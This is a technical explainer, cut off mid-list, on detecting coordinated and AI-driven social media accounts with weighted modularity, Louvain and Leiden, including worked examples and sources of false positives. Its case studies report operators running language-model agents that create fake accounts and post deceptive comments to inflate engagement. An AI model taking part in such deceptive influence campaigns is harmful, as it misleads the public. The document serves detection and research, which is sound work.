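# Weighted modularity for finding coordinated AI-driven accounts, and its false positives

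## Campaigns, accounts and graphs: the terms of the problem

Community detection divides a network into groups whose members are more strongly connected to each other than to everyone else. Analysts apply it to social media accounts, hoping that a campaign run by one hidden operator will stand out as a group. They build a network from how often accounts reply to, repost or imitate one another, then usually run an algorithm that searches for the division with the highest weighted modularity. This score compares the activity within groups with the activity expected if accounts were linked at random. The algorithm will return groups for almost any network, so finding a group doesn't show that it is a campaign. This problem has become more pressing since operators began using language models to run their accounts.

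A coordinated campaign is a set of accounts that one operator directs, or that act on a shared plan, to influence what others see or think. This definition does not require deception, though platforms' rules usually do. Facebook introduced the phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in July 2018 and has reworded its definition since. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 125 papers, traces these changes. The 2018 wording covered pages or people who cooperate to deceive others about their identity or activities, and the 2019 wording made fake accounts central. In 2021 Facebook added a category called "coordinated social harm" for networks of mostly genuine users who organise to break its rules, in effect acknowledging that coordination does not require fake accounts. Meta, Facebook's parent company, still treats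 false identity as the core of the offence. According to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), it removes networks for how they behave, regardless of what they post.

### Automated, AI-driven, coordinated, inauthentic

The word "bot" tends to run four properties together. Any of them can occur without the other three.

An account is automated if software publishes its posts without a person triggering each one. One example is an account that posts a river's water level every hour and says in its profile that it is a bot. A short script fills in the number, the account works alone, and it deceives nobody.

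An AI-driven account is one whose posts, and often whose choices of when and to whom to post, come from a language model. A slightly artificial example is a consultant who posts under her own name but has a chatbot write every word and pastes each post in by hand. Some of her readers might feel cheated if they knew, but she passes the test Meta applies because she has not lied about who she is.

Accounts are coordinated if they follow a common plan or a common director. Members of a residents' association who agree to complain about a bus route at noon on Monday, from their own accounts and in their own words, are coordinated, and under the definition above they are running a legitimate coordinated campaign. Mannocci and colleagues give larger examples of legitimate coordination, including boycotts, protests and the messages that democratic institutions put out together in an emergency.

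An inauthentic account misrepresents who is behind it. A man who works alone and types every post himself runs an inauthentic account if he posts as an invented nurse in another city. Anonymity alone does not make an account inauthentic. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, argue that people who conceal their names misrepresent themselves only if they pretend to be somebody else, and that concealment may be necessary and legitimate under a totalitarian regime.

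The boundaries are less clear in practice. In *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, Gleicher (2020), writing as Facebook's head of security policy, described grey areas between acceptable and deceptive conduct. Coordination has a grey area too, because people can act alike without a plan. Malkamäki and colleagues mention users who all react to the same divisive news event. Such users form an organic community, a group whose members interact or act alike of their own accord, as fans, activists and readers of one news source do.

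Of the four properties, only coordination is a relation between accounts, so studying the links between accounts provides evidence about coordination but little about the other three. To show that a coordinated group is also AI-driven, an analyst needs separate evidence from the text, the timing or the operator's own tools.

### What campaigns look like in 2026

Meta found generative AI in every covert influence network described in its August 2026 report. In some networks, though, the AI only generated profile photos, and an account with a generated portrait is not AI-driven if a person writes its posts. The network that came closest to using fully AI-driven accounts operated from Israel, and Meta believes it worked for several paying clients. Its operators ran main accounts that posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists. Clusters of automated accounts then used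 a commercial AI service to write comments that fitted each post, which made the main accounts look popular. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts, and about 248,000 accounts had followed at least one of the Instagram ones.

The same report includes case studies of eight other networks, most of them far smaller. The counts below combine Facebook and Instagram accounts and exclude Pages and Groups.

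| Origin (main audiences) | Accounts removed | How the network drew attention, according to Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Israel (France, UK, Australia and others) | 1,259 | Automated accounts commented on the main accounts |
| Iran (Azerbaijan) | 111 | Fake accounts boosted the network's own media brands and commented on genuine ones |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria (US, Germany and others) | 88 | One cluster posted links to chosen Pages; another posted identical messages in quick succession |
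| Iran (United States) | 35 | Invented Americans ran meme accounts and tagged journalists and politicians |
| Iran (Nigeria, South Africa and others) | 34 | Fake accounts commented on the network's posts and wrote in local activist groups |
| Russia (Ukraine, Moldova, Libya and others) | 16 | Pages posed as local organisations and bought advertising |
| Russia (mainly France) | 15 | A fake think tank with invented analysts bought advertising |
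| France and Spain (France and African countries) | 14 | Pages with local branding bought advertising |
| Russia (Hungary) | 6 | Pages posed as local media and bought advertising |

The median network in the table had 34 accounts. Meta described accounts that boosted one another or posted in unison in only four of the nine cases. The others bought their audience or sought out strangers. Meta's summaries run to a few paragraphs each, so the lack of any mention of mutual boosting is weak evidence that none took place, but the pattern suggests that some campaigns won't look like tightly connected groups of accounts. A small campaign can still find readers. About 79,400 accounts followed the Instagram accounts of the Iranian network aimed at Americans, and a Meta spokesperson described the engagement to Axios as "meaningful but limited" (*Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians,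 journalists*, 2026).

Three weeks after Meta's report, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026), in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, reported in The New York Times that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built more autonomous, though "crude", campaigns on Chinese open-source models, which anyone may download and modify. The operators used the models to run hundreds of agents, programs that operate software and complete tasks on their own. The agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics. American officials, who spoke anonymously, called it one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage, from creating the accounts to coordinating their messages.

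One of the Israeli groups was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company whose founders had worked for the spyware maker NSO Group. The Jerusalem Post (2026), summarizing the investigation, reported that IntelEye operated roughly 1,000 AI-powered fake accounts, which published material both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ahead of Israeli elections. Maor Sellek, a co-founder, told the Times that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and handed them to agents running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He said the agents left comments to raise engagement, without much success. He described the work as "defensive research and testing" into how people could misuse poorly safeguarded models, and said IntelEye "does not operate influence campaigns".

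Meta wrote in August that it had not yet seen hostile operators use agentic AI extensively, while the Times described agents that ran whole campaigns. Both can be right, since hundreds of agents running crude campaigns are a small part of the activity on platforms of that size. The case for full autonomy rests on anonymous officials, unnamed researchers and one company's description of its own experiment. Meta can inspect the accounts directly, but it has an interest in reporting that its defences hold. Later cases point to growing use of AI but do not settle the matter. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian operation, the Iranian one combining planted articles with mass commenting. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, points out that it is also unclear whether any of this changes opinions.

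### Why analysts study links

One comment from a "child" account gives a reader little basis for judging the account, because the comment fits the post above it and the profile may have a face and a biography. Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told the Times that agents can "blend in and look more like a human user". Some accounts have no text to judge. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan, which it thinks somebody mass-produced and stored for later use.

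The relations between accounts are harder to disguise. A "child" account exists to promote a "mother" account, so its activity has to be directed at the mother, and the operator can obscure the pattern only by having the child interact with outsiders too. The Iranian personas on Instagram that The Record (2026) described in March had the same two layers, with a second set of accounts amplifying the posts of the first. Researchers outside the platform can also often see who replied to whom, though they rarely have its records of which devices and internet addresses accounts share. Even for the platform, those records have limits, since several of the networks in the table used proxy servers to hide their location.

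Mannocci and colleagues break coordination down into actors, the activities they perform and the goals they pursue. Links between accounts record actors and activities but not goals, yet campaigns and organic communities differ mainly in their goals and direction.

### A graph of ten accounts

A graph represents things and the connections between them. For example, a graph could show ten accounts, A to J, and the replies and reposts they exchange in one week. Each of the six pairs among A, B, C and D exchanges five replies or reposts. The other six accounts are less active and form a ring in which E exchanges three replies with F, F three with G, and so on to J, which exchanges three with E. D and E exchange two replies, the only connection between the two groups.

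In the graph, each account is a node, and a link joins each pair of accounts that interacted. Here a link's weight is the number of replies and reposts between the two accounts, in either direction. An account's strength is the sum of the weights of its links. A has three links of weight 5, so its strength is 15. D also has three links of weight 5, plus the thread of weight 2 with E, so its strength is 17. F has a strength of 6. The weights of all the links add up to 50, with 30 among A to D, 18 around the ring and 2 on the thread.

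A partition divides all the nodes into groups that do not overlap. The natural partition here puts A to D in one group and E to J in the other, which places 48 of the 50 units of weight inside a group. The weight inside groups is not enough to judge a partition, because a single group of all ten accounts would contain all 50 units. Modularity therefore takes the share of weight inside the groups and subtracts the share expected there if links formed at random and every account kept its strength.

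A group with more weight inside it than such a comparison predicts is called a community, or cluster. The term describes only the weights and doesn't imply that the members feel any connection to each other. A to D could be four accounts under one operator, but they could equally be four cousins planning a wedding, while the six quiet accounts in the ring belong to the campaign.

This example is an interaction graph, whose links record replies, reposts or mentions. Analysts also build similarity graphs, whose links record how similarly two accounts behave, for instance how many web addresses both have shared. Two accounts can have a heavy link in a similarity graph even if they have never interacted. The accounts in the Ukrainian and Bulgarian network that posted identical messages in quick succession would stand out in a similarity graph but might have no links in an interaction graph.

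### Three ways to be wrong

A false positive is a finding of coordination where there is none, and it can occur at the level of an account, a cluster or a public claim.

In an account-level false positive, the analyst has found a real campaign but wrongly included a bystander. For example, a retired teacher might like one of the campaign's fake news pages and reply to it every morning. Because her links run to the campaign, the algorithm puts her in its cluster. In a cluster-level false positive, the group contains no campaign, and the analyst has mistaken a fan club or a circle of activists for one. A false public claim is a published statement that is wrong about whether a campaign exists or about further details, such as who ran it and why.

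Public claims have the most parts that can be wrong. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* (2026) asserts that the accounts promoting the chipmaker Nvidia were fake, that they belonged to one network, and that the network goes back to an Israeli influence operation that says it has closed. A graph of replies could support only the second assertion. The IntelEye case also combines separate claims. Nobody disputes that one company controlled about 1,000 accounts, so an analyst who had flagged them as acting under common direction would have been right about every account and about the cluster. But Sellek denies that the company ran an influence campaign, and no pattern of links could settle that question.

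Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to a campaign. The base rate is the share of all examined accounts that belong to one. When the base rate is very low, even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent people.

### From a dense cluster to a campaign

An analyst who moves from "these accounts form a dense cluster" to "these accounts are a coordinated campaign" relies on four premises.

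- (A) Campaign accounts direct more weight at each other than chance predicts.
- (B) The method returns them as one group.
- (C) The excess is not itself a product of chance.
- (D) No innocent group produces the same pattern.

To check the premises, analysts must first define "chance", which they do with a null model, a random graph or random behaviour that they compare with what they observe. The choice of model matters because one that assumes every account is equally active would make any ten busy people look coordinated.

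Premises A and B together imply that a campaign will produce a cluster. The analyst wants to infer a campaign from a cluster, which is valid only if nothing else produces clusters. Premise C rules out chance as a cause, and premise D rules out ordinary people. The analyst will usually miss a campaign if A or B is false, but will accuse innocent people if C or D is false.

The cases from 2026 already give reasons to doubt A and B. Networks that buy advertising or court journalists may have few links among their own accounts, and IntelEye's agents, some for Netanyahu and some against, could have fallen into two opposing clusters even though they had one owner. D is the hardest of the four to establish because an analyst can simulate chance repeatedly but has no complete list of the innocent reasons people act alike.

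## Weighted modularity: definition, calculation and search

Calculating modularity requires an exact figure for the weight that chance would put inside the groups. Newman and Girvan proposed one in 2004 for graphs whose links are either present or absent. In the same year Newman, in *Analysis of weighted networks* (2004), extended it to weighted links:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{c_i=c_j}\Bigl(A_{ij}-\frac{k_i\,k_j}{2m}\Bigr)$$

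The symbols have these meanings:

- $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between accounts i and j, or 0 if they have no link.
- $k_i$ is the strength of account i.
- $m$ is the total weight of all links. Every link adds its weight to the strength of two accounts, so all the strengths together come to $2m$.
- $c_i$ is the group that contains account i. The condition $c_i=c_j$ under the summation sign means that only pairs within a group count.
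- The sum runs over pairs in both orders, A with B and also B with A. Dividing by $2m$ instead of $m$ corrects for the double counting.

The term $k_i k_j/2m$ is the weight that chance would put between i and j. Newman's device for deriving it is to replace every link of weight n by n parallel links of weight 1, so that five replies between two accounts become five separate links. Now cut every link in the middle. Account i has $k_i$ loose ends, and the whole graph has $2m$. If the ends reconnect at random, each of i's ends meets one of j's with a probability of about $k_j/2m$, which makes the expected number of links between them $k_i k_j/2m$. (The exact denominator is $2m-1$, since an end cannot meet itself, as McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, point out. In a large graph the difference is negligible.)

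Treating a weighted link as several parallel links also works for fractional weights if the analyst chooses a smaller unit. Weights of 0.5 and 1.25, for example, become two links and five links of 0.25 each. Multiplying every weight by the same number therefore leaves Q unchanged. A graph of 20 replies gets the same score as a graph of 20,000 replies distributed in the same proportions, though the smaller graph is much weaker evidence.

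Newman gave some evidence that the weights are worth keeping. He built artificial networks of 128 nodes in four groups of 32, where the average node had as many links outside its group as inside. A method that ignored weights could not find the groups. Once links inside groups weighed more than 1.5 times as much as links between them, a weighted version placed over three quarters of the nodes correctly, and above a ratio of 2 it placed nearly all of them. In a real network of sixteen rhesus monkeys, weighted by how often they groomed each other, the unweighted method found no groups, while the weighted one separated the females from most of the males. Both tests used an older search method that removes links one at a time. They show that weights carry information about groups, but they give little evidence of how well a search for the highest Q would use it.

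### Two triangles, worked through

The formula is easier to calculate group by group. The pairs inside a group count each of its links twice, and the products $k_i k_j$ over all those pairs add up to the square of the group's total strength. Writing $W_c$ for the weight inside group c and $S_c$ for the sum of its members' strengths gives:

$$Q = \sum_{c}\left(\frac{W_c}{m}-\left(\frac{S_c}{2m}\right)^2\right)$$

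McDiarmid and Skerman call the total of the $W_c/m$ terms the edge contribution and the total of the squared terms the degree tax. Larger groups raise the edge contribution because fewer links run between groups, but they also raise the degree tax. If one group holds every account, both equal 1, so Q is 0. The natural partition of the previous section's ten accounts has a Q of 0.43.

A smaller example graph has six accounts. A, B and C form a triangle whose three links each have weight 5. D, E and F form another triangle, with links of weight 1. One link of weight 2 joins C to D. The total weight m is 15 + 3 + 2 = 20, and the strengths of A to F are 10, 10, 12, 4, 2 and 2, which add up to 2m = 40.

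| Group | Weight inside | Group strength | Share of weight inside | Share expected by chance | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 15 | 32 | 15/20 = 0.75 | (32/40)² = 0.64 | 0.11 |
| D, E, F | 3 | 8 | 3/20 = 0.15 | (8/40)² = 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Both | 18 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

No other partition of these six accounts scores higher than 0.22. C and D are in separate groups even though the weight between them is 2, more than the 12 × 4/40 = 1.2 expected by chance. Putting D with A, B and C would also pair D with A and with B. The expected weight is 1 for each of those pairs, and neither pair has a link.

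The network has seven links, three of them in each triangle. If each link counts as 1 instead of its weight, each triangle has half of the total strength and contributes 3/7 − (1/2)², so Q rises to 0.357.

The triangles contain 90% of the total weight, compared with 86% of the links when all links count equally. The weighted score is still lower because the expected share rises much more, from 50% to 68%. A, B and C have 80% of all the strength, so links placed at random would mostly fall among them anyway. Q therefore measures how far the weight inside groups exceeds what the members' activity predicts, not how intensely the members interact. A published value of Q means little unless the analyst says how the links were weighted, since the same accounts in the same groups score 0.22 with these weights and 0.357 without them.

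The two triangles contribute the same amount, 0.11, though one contains five times as much weight as the other. DasGupta and Desai (2011), in *On the Complexity of Newman's Community Finding Approach*, prove that the two halves of any two-group partition contribute equally. If a graph splits into a campaign and everybody else, an analyst therefore can't tell from the contributions to Q which half is the campaign.

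A score of zero means that a division has no more weight inside its groups than chance would put there. Newman wrote in 2004 that values of "around 0.3 or more" usually indicate a good division, but later work has shown that chance alone can produce such scores, as the section on clusters in pure chance explains. The rule also gives conflicting results for the two triangles, which pass it if the analyst ignores the weights and fail it if he uses them. In addition, a score of 0.3 can be strong for one graph and poor for another, because the highest possible score depends on the number of groups. McDiarmid and Skerman show that a partition into k groups can never score more than 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.9 for ten.

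### What the score has to do with flow

Analysts often describe a community as a place where attention or information circulates. *Laplacian Dynamics and Multiscale Modular Structure in Networks* (Lambiotte, Delvenne and Barahona, 2008) uses random walks to derive an exact counterpart to this idea for modularity.

Imagine a reader who clicks from account to account along the links and chooses each link with a probability proportional to its weight. From C, the reader goes to A with probability 5/12, to B with probability 5/12 and to D with probability 2/12. After many clicks, the chance of finding the reader at account i settles at $k_i/2m$, whatever the starting point. (This requires a connected graph that is not bipartite. In a bipartite graph the accounts fall into two sets with links only between the sets, and the reader would alternate between them forever.)

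The probability that the reader is at i and then clicks through to j is the probability of being at i, $k_i/2m$, times the probability of choosing that link, $A_{ij}/k_i$, which equals $A_{ij}/2m$. Summing this over all pairs in the same group gives the probability that the reader is still in the same group after one click, which is 0.90 for the two triangles. Two readers who wander independently are both in the first triangle with probability 0.8² and both in the second with probability 0.2², so they are in the same group with probability 0.68. Q is the first probability minus the second, 0.90 − 0.68 = 0.22.

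Modularity is therefore the chance that a random walker stays in its group for one step, minus the chance that two independent walkers are in the same group. A high score means that flow stays inside the groups, but only in this sense. The derivation doesn't require choosing a null model, because the term $k_i k_j/2m$ follows from the walk itself.

Both triangles contribute 0.11 to Q, but the walk shows that the quiet one exceeds chance by much more. A reader in the busy triangle stays there with probability 30/32, or 0.94, against 0.80 by chance, an excess of about 0.14. In the quiet triangle the probability is 6/8, or 0.75, against 0.20 by chance, an excess of 0.55. McDiarmid and Skerman call this excess the relative modularity of a group, and Q is its average over groups, weighted by each group's share of strength. An analyst interested in one suspicious group would learn more from that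 group's relative modularity than from Q.

The walker is a mathematical device, and its path need not resemble the path of any real post. In a similarity graph, nothing travels along the links. Even in a graph of replies, the equality with Q holds only for a walk of one step, and Lambiotte and colleagues stress that modularity does not capture longer patterns of flow. They and others have since used longer walks to find groups of different sizes. *Random Walks, Markov Processes and the Multiscale Modular Organization of Complex Networks* (Lambiotte, Delvenne and Barahona, 2015) shows an artificial network of 16 nodes whose best partition changes from 16 groups to 8, then 4, then 2 as the walk gets longer.

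### Replies have a direction

The formula so far treats a reply from A to B like a reply from B to A. Leicht and Newman (2007), in *Community structure in directed networks*, proposed a version that keeps the direction, and Chakraborty, Dalmia and colleagues (2016), in *Metrics for Community Analysis*, give it for weighted links:

$$Q = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{c_i=c_j}\Bigl(A_{ij}-\frac{k_i^{out}\,k_j^{in}}{m}\Bigr)$$

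Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the link from i to j, $k_i^{out}$ is the total weight that i sends, and $k_j^{in}$ is the total weight that j receives. The factor is 1/m because each directed link now appears in the sum only once. *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) still gives the unweighted form of this formula as standard.

The "Mother-Child" network in the previous section shows why direction might matter. Suppose a graph records 1,000 replies. A child account has written 20 and received 1, and a popular mother account has written 2 and received 200. The mother receives a fifth of all replies, so the directed formula predicts 20 × 200/1000 = 4 replies from child to mother by chance. If the analyst observes 4, there is no excess. The undirected formula pools the replies each account sends and receives, so it predicts only 21 × 202/2000, or about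 2.1, and gives an excess of 1.9. In the other direction, the directed formula predicts 0.002 replies, so it gives a single reply from mother to child far more weight than the undirected formula does.

Leicht and Newman's examples suggest that the gain from using link direction varies. On a network of 1,225 American political blogs, their method put 97% of the conservative blogs in one community and 93% of the liberal ones in the other, but ignoring direction gave very similar results. They then built a network of 32 nodes with links placed at random, except that links between two halves tended to point from the first half to the second. The undirected method could not recover the halves, but the directed method misplaced only one node.

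In that second result, neither half was denser than the rest of the network. The directed method found groups that differed only in who addressed whom, so a directed "community" can be something other than a dense group. The random-walk interpretation no longer applies either. Lambiotte and colleagues show that, for directed graphs, the walker's chance of staying in a group leads to a different score from the directed formula. The walker-based score favours groups in which flow persists, while the directed formula favours groups with many links.

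### Why the best partition is out of reach

Although each partition is easy to score, finding the one with the highest score is hard, partly because there are so many. Six accounts have 203 possible partitions, ten have 115,975, and twenty have about 52 trillion.

Clever methods can often solve a problem without checking every candidate, but Brandes, Delling and colleagues proved in *Maximizing Modularity is hard* that no such method is likely to exist for maximizing modularity. Their proof starts from a puzzle known to be hard, which is to divide a list of numbers into sets of three that all have the same sum. They turn any such puzzle into a graph with one clique (a set of nodes that all link to each other) for each set the puzzle requires, and one extra node for each number. The node for the number 3, for example, has three links to every clique.

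The best partition of this graph puts each clique in its own group and spreads the extra nodes among the groups. The number of links inside groups is the same however the extra nodes are spread, so only the degree tax can vary. The tax is lowest when all the groups have equal strength, which is possible only if the numbers divide into sets with equal sums. A fast method for finding the highest modularity of any graph would therefore also solve any such puzzle quickly.

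Problems with this property are called NP-hard. A fast method for any one of them would give fast methods for thousands of others. Decades of work have found no such method, and almost all computer scientists think none exists. The result also covers weighted graphs, because an unweighted graph is a weighted graph in which every weight is 1.

Getting close to the maximum is also hard. DasGupta and Desai proved that for some dense graphs no fast method can guarantee a score within about 0.06% of the best, unless every NP-hard problem can be solved quickly. *The parameterised complexity of computing the maximum modularity of a graph* (2018) reports a stronger result, that no fast method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the maximum on every graph. Both results concern the worst case. DasGupta and Desai's hard graphs have a maximum close to zero, so a tiny shortfall is a large percentage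 of it. For small graphs, exact solutions are often practical. Aref, Mostajabdaveh and Chheda (2023), in *Heuristic Modularity Maximization Algorithms for Community Detection Rarely Return an Optimal Partition*, solved 80 graphs of up to 2,812 links exactly on a laptop. A graph of a platform's accounts can have billions of links, so at that scale analysts rely on heuristics, which usually find a good partition but do not guarantee the best one.

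### Louvain

The best-known heuristic takes its name from the Belgian university where its authors worked. Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, described it as two phases that alternate:

1. Put every account in a group of its own.
2. Visit the accounts one after another. For each, calculate how Q would change if the account moved to the group of one of its neighbours. Make the move that raises Q most, or leave the account where it is if no move raises Q.
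3. Keep going round until a full round produces no moves.
4. Merge each group into a single node. The links between two groups become one link with their combined weight, and the weight inside a group becomes a loop from the new node to itself.
5. Repeat from step 2 on the smaller graph, and stop when nothing changes.

The method is fast because the gain from a move is cheap to calculate. When a lone account i joins group C, Q changes by

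$$\Delta Q = \frac{k_{i,C}}{m}-\frac{k_i S_C}{2m^2}$$

where $k_{i,C}$ is the weight of i's links to members of C. This is simply the weight that the move brings inside the group, less the weight that chance would have put there. The algorithm needs only the account's own links and a running total of each group's strength. For an account that already belongs to a group, the change is the gain from joining the new group minus the gain from rejoining the old one.

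On the two triangles, with accounts visited in alphabetical order, Louvain makes these moves:

| Round | Account | What happens | Change in Q | Q afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Every account is alone | | −0.230 |
| 1 | A | Joins B | +0.125 | −0.105 |
| 1 | B | Stays | 0 | −0.105 |
| 1 | C | Joins A and B | +0.200 | 0.095 |
| 1 | D | Joins E (F would be as good) | +0.040 | 0.135 |
| 1 | E | Leaves D and joins F | +0.005 | 0.140 |
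| 1 | F | Stays | 0 | 0.140 |
| 2 | D | Joins E and F | +0.080 | 0.220 |

When D first comes up, joining the busy triangle would lower Q by 0.06, even though D's heaviest link goes there, because the triangle's strength of 32 makes the chance term larger than the link's weight. E's move leaves D alone again, but D rejoins E in the second round. A third round produces no moves. The algorithm then merges each triangle into one node and tests whether the two nodes should join. Joining them would lower Q by 0.22, so it stops. In this example, the algorithm has found the best partition.

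In 2008, Blondel and colleagues used Louvain to divide a graph of 118 million web pages in 152 minutes, which was remarkably fast for the time. They also tested it on the call records of 2.6 million customers of a Belgian mobile phone company, weighting each link by the number of calls between two people. Although the algorithm did not use the customers' languages, in 35 of the 36 communities with more than 10,000 members, over 85% of members spoke the same language. This is good evidence that Louvain finds real divisions, but those divisions can come from a shared language, here French or Dutch, rather than a coordinated campaign.

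Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023), in a retrospective on the 2008 paper, counted just over 20,000 citations of it and listed implementations in popular tools such as Gephi, a program for drawing networks. They add that many people treat community detection and modularity maximisation as the same thing, which partly explains why a "cluster" in an influence report is so often just a Louvain group.

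### Leiden, and the groups that Louvain leaves broken

Louvain can produce a group whose parts have no links between them, a flaw that users largely overlooked for a decade. For example, it may group two circles of fans with a popular streamer who is their only connection. If the streamer's other contacts form their own group later in the same phase, the algorithm moves the streamer there, so the two circles share a group with no link between them. Each fan's links go mostly to members of that group, so no single move raises Q, and the algorithm leaves everybody in place. It then merges the group into one node, which no later step can split.

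Separating the two circles would always raise the score, because no weight within groups would be lost and the expected weight subtracted from the score would fall. Louvain misses this improvement because it moves accounts one at a time. An analyst who accepted the result without checking it would report a connection between people who have none.

*From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) measured how often Louvain produces badly connected communities in six large real networks, including product and citation networks. It counted a community as badly connected if dividing it further would raise modularity. Up to 25% of Louvain's communities were badly connected, and up to 16% were disconnected. After a single run, usually only around 1% were disconnected. Running Louvain again from its own result, a common way to improve modularity, did raise modularity, but it also increased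 the number of disconnected communities, almost tenfold on some networks.

Their replacement, the Leiden algorithm, adds a phase between moving and merging:

1. Move accounts between groups as Louvain does, but after the first visit return only to accounts whose neighbours have moved.
2. Refine each group. Put its members back into groups of one, and let them merge again only with other members of the same group, and only where they are well connected to it. Choose at random among the merges that raise Q, with larger gains more likely.
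3. Merge the refined subgroups into single nodes. Nodes from the same original group start the next round together, but the algorithm can now separate them.

In the streamer example, the refining phase would split the two circles of fans into two subgroups, because there are no links between them, and the next round could put them in separate communities. Traag and colleagues prove that every community Leiden returns is connected, and that repeatedly rerunning the algorithm from its own result leads to a partition in which moving any subset of a community elsewhere would not raise the score.

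The stronger guarantee takes many runs to reach. In the first run, Leiden produced more badly connected communities than Louvain, and it did better only from the second run on. On the largest citation network, it needed over 750 runs on average before a run first left the partition unchanged. Each run is quick, though, and Leiden's first run was between 1.6 and more than 20 times faster than Louvain's on the six networks.

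*Maintaining Leiden Communities in Large Dynamic Graphs* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an anomaly-detection system at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, that uses Leiden on a graph far larger than those in these tests, with 100 million nodes and 2 billion links. Recomputing the communities from scratch took several hours, so the researchers developed a version that updates only the parts of the partition affected by new links. It was up to five orders of magnitude faster than earlier updating methods.

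### How far the result is from the best

Neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring partition. Aref and colleagues compared eight heuristics with the exact optimum on their 80 small graphs. On average, the heuristics found a best partition for 19.4% of the graphs. Leiden did so for 36.2%, and Combo, the most successful, for 55%.

Many partitions that scored more than 95% of the maximum still differed substantially from any best partition, so a nearly optimal score does not ensure nearly the right groups. In a network of one person's Facebook friends, the best partition had 28 communities and a score of 0.7157714. Combo reached 0.7157709 with only 13 communities. The two partitions were still close by a standard measure of similarity, at 0.949 out of 1, so most of the people were probably grouped alike and the disagreement lay in the small communities. Disagreement there is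 especially harmful when looking for a campaign of a dozen accounts, which would itself be a small community.

These graphs were tiny by social media standards, and the highest-scoring partition is not necessarily the true one, as Aref and colleagues say. But larger graphs are unlikely to be easier. The usual precaution is to run the algorithm many times with the accounts in a different order, since the order affects the result, and keep the highest-scoring partition. *Beyond Direct Retweets* (2026), a study of Italian Twitter during the pandemic, did this with Leiden and found 77 communities of verified users. Keeping only that partition discards useful information, though. If a group of twelve accounts appears in it but in few of the others, the grouping may reflect only the order in which the algorithm visited the accounts.

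## What the links and weights stand for

Modularity treats weight as closeness, so the more weight two accounts share, the more the score gains from placing them in one group, whatever the weight measures. Newman pointed out in the paper that introduced the weighted formula that traffic between Los Angeles and Tokyo is very heavy, though the two cities are neither alike nor close together. He therefore restricted his method to networks where a heavier link means a closer connection or a greater similarity. The algorithm receives only numbers, so the analyst has to make sure that the links in a graph of accounts meet this condition.

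### Opponents and admirers

A heavy link should mean that two accounts belong together, but with replies it often doesn't. Suppose Ann and Ben support one party, and Cal and Dee support another. In one week Ann and Ben exchange 2 friendly replies, and so do Cal and Dee. Ann and Cal exchange 20 angry ones, and so do Ben and Dee. The total weight is 44 and every account has a strength of 22, so however the four are split into two pairs, half of the weight would be expected to fall within the pairs by chance. Grouping the allies gives a Q of 4/44 − 0.5 = −0.41. Grouping the opponents gives 40/44 − 0.5 = +0.41, the highest score possible here. The algorithm would therefore report Ann and Cal as one community and Ben and Dee as another, although both pairs spent the week arguing.

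Newman mentions that sociologists sometimes record animosity as a negative weight, but his formula assumes that no weight is below zero. To use negative weights, an analyst would have to classify every reply as friendly or hostile and then use a different formula.

Reposts are a safer sign of agreement than mentions, quotes or replies. According to *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023), a study of politicians in nine countries, a retweet is generally evidence of endorsement, while the other three can be positive, negative or neutral. But *Antagonism also Flows through Retweets* (2017) found that, across 12 communities of Brazilian football supporters on Twitter, fans of rival clubs retweeted each other more than they retweeted fans of clubs they had no quarrel with. These retweets bring rivals closer together in a retweet graph.

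Even when reposts mean agreement, the resulting groups may just be people who agree. *Evaluating the Relationship Between News Source Sharing and Political Beliefs* (2023) ran Louvain on a retweet graph of 114,673 accounts and got a Q of about 0.48. The two largest of the 440 communities held 75% of the accounts, and one leaned centre-right and the other centre-left.

Reposts also have a direction, which analysts often drop. *Multifaceted polarisation and information reliability in climate change discussions* (2024), for example, uses retweet graphs with undirected links. To see what this can do, suppose that 100 hired accounts each repost a politician ten times in a month, and that 300 real supporters each repost her twice. None of the 400 reposts anybody else, and she reposts nobody. All the links of such an account i lead to her, so Louvain's formula for the gain from joining her group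 C simplifies to

$$\Delta Q = \frac{k_i}{m}\Bigl(1-\frac{S_C}{2m}\Bigr)$$

This is always positive, because her group without i has less strength than the whole graph. All 400 accounts, hired or not, therefore end up in her group. If an analyst calls the group of 401 a campaign, 301 of the accusations are false, including the one against the politician, who may never have heard of the hired accounts.

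The directed formula would not separate them either, because its gain is also positive as long as somebody outside her group receives reposts. But a graph that keeps direction does show that the accounts around her reposted her and she never reposted them, so the analyst can see that she did nothing to connect herself to them.

### Linking accounts that act alike

A similarity graph avoids this mistake. The politician reposted nothing, so she has no links and drops out. The hired accounts are linked to each other because they reposted the same posts, even though they never interacted. This is the main reason to use similarity graphs to find campaigns. But while a link in an interaction graph records something one account did to another, a link in a similarity graph is calculated, and the analyst's choices in that calculation determine which accounts are linked.

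Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general procedure that later researchers have adapted. It starts with a conjecture about what independent people would rarely do, such as posting the same long sequence of hashtags on the same day. The analyst then:

1. makes a table with a row for each account and a column for each item, such as a web link, a hashtag or a reposted post;
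2. gives common items less weight;
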